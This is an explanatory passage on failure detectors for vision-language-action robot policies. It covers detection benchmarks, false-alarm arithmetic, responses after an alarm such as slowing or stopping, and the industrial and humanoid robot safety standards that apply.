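For π0, predicting failure on every run got a higher F1 score than either detector. F1 doesn't count successful runs that correctly raise no alarm, so constant alarms score well when failures are common. If a share $p$ of runs fail, constant alarms score $2p/(1+p)$, and a score of 0.73 corresponds to failure in about 58% of runs. The detectors' scores are also averages over nine thresholds, including some that nobody would use in practice. Still, the results give little reason to trust either detector with π0 in changed conditions.

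An alarm that comes after the cup has fallen can save time but not the cup. In the real-robot examples shown for SAFE, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore counted only alarms raised by the moment of failure, and averaged the share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Their real-robot results cover eight tasks, with one held out at a time:

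| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 44.5% | 25.1% |
| SAFE, version without memory | 40.1% | 20.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| Euclidean distance | 45.1% | 8.3% |

A detector that flagged runs at random as they began would average 20%, since it would flag the same share of failed runs as successful ones. So even the best detector was only slightly better than chance at giving a warning in time on an unseen task. The timing is also approximate, because an AI model was used to mark when each failure began in the videos. For *FailureSpot*, people marked these moments frame by frame.

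Seligmann and colleagues tested their detector on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy. Averaged over the tasks, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.94 for the policy X-VLA and 0.77 for π0.5, where 1 is perfect. This measure rises with the share of runs that fail, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for SAFE, though they look much better.

In all these tests, failure means the robot didn't complete its task. An arm that delivers a cup after knocking someone's wrist would normally count as successful, so the results don't measure how well a detector prevents injuries.

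### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can make a robot useless. A detector that checks 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them give a false alarm, that is

$$10 \times 3600 \times 0.001 = 36$$

false alarms an hour. If each one stops the robot for 30 seconds, it loses 18 minutes of every hour. A limit of 10% per run gives the same number if the robot completes 360 ten-second runs an hour.

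Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the robot responds. If errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be one in a billion, or about one false response every three years of continuous work. But glare that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a tenth of a second later, so the real benefit is much smaller. Waiting for two more checks also delays the response by 0.2 seconds.

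Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how often the robot fails. Let $\pi$ here be the share of runs that fail, TPR the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and FPR the share of successful runs that do. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

If half the runs fail, as in the SAFE tests on the real arm, a detector that catches 80% of failures and interrupts 10% of successful runs would be correct in 89% of its alarms. The warehouse robot fails only about five times in its 500 daily picks. The same detector would catch four of those failures but also raise about 50 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. As a robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of its alarms are false, and its operators are more likely to start ignoring them.

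### What to do after an alarm

Slowing down reduces the harm from a collision and gives other systems more time to respond. Slowing an arm to a fifth of its speed cuts its kinetic energy to 1/25. If its hand was moving at 0.5 metres per second, the position error from an image 150 milliseconds old falls from 7.5 centimetres to 1.5. Slowing down helps when input is doubtful or outdated, but it doesn't stop a robot from walking over a cliff edge it can't see.

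Switching to another sensor works if that sensor can detect the same hazard. For example, a walking robot with covered cameras can detect a stair with its feet. Radar could detect obstacles when the sun blinds a camera, but it couldn't detect the color of a traffic light.

A person can often resolve a situation that the software can't, but the robot needs something safe to do while it waits. If an operator takes five seconds to respond, an arm that keeps moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 metres in that time. Many robots may also request help at once, as Waymo's did in the power cut.

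The best response depends on the type of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector identifies the three most likely of ten failure types, so that engineers can prepare for the most dangerous by having the robot stop, retry or hand over control. In one demonstration, the alarm paused a real arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom. A correction moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the arm then picked it up. The team presents this as an illustration and gives no success rate for such corrections.

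A detector of this kind is also too slow to protect a person's hand on its own. In one simulated benchmark, VLA-TuG produces a new score only when the policy plans a new chunk of actions, every 400 milliseconds. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 20 centimetres between scores.

Stopping is usually the safest choice for an arm bolted to a table, though not if it has pinned someone's hand. A driverless car that stops can block an ambulance. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over. As a rough model, treat the robot as a rigid pole with its mass at a height $h$ of 0.7 metres, pivoting freely at the ankle. From a small initial lean $\theta_0$, the lean grows as

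$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\big(t\sqrt{g/h}\big),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of 1 degree becomes 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. Someone standing beside the robot has little time to move away. It would be safer to keep the balance controller running while the robot crouches or kneels, which it may be able to do without its cameras.

### What the standards cover

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but is blinded by low sun. Manufacturers have to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the vehicle's response and search for conditions they haven't thought of. They then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular sensor or a minimum detection rate.

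ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and new editions came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, an anonymous web page, Part 2 now incorporates an earlier specification that limits the force and pressure of contact between robots and people. These limits help when perception fails, because a robot that can't press hard is less dangerous even to a person it fails to detect.

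Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in a press release that its MR-1 arm had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The arm has built-in distance sensing and adjusts its speed when something moves nearby. Its safety functions meet "performance level d", which in ISO 13849-1 means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure covers faults in the safety system, not the chance that a working sensor fails to detect a hand. The company doesn't report how often the arm detected people in tests.

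The VLA detectors are far from this level of assurance. Seligmann and colleagues state that their detector offers no formal safety guarantee and can't be the sole safeguard in safety-critical settings, especially around people. Engineers can still use the detector to save time and prevent breakages if a separate system protects people.

The existing standards don't fully cover robots that have to balance. According to a project proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The planned ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. By mid-2026, ISO had listed it as a committee draft, an early version that its experts were still reviewing.

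In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, says ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. She says the new hazards it has to address include falls after a loss of power. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026 and excludes conditions such as extreme climates and freezers. The standard applies only to industrial robots, so it won't cover humanoids in homes.
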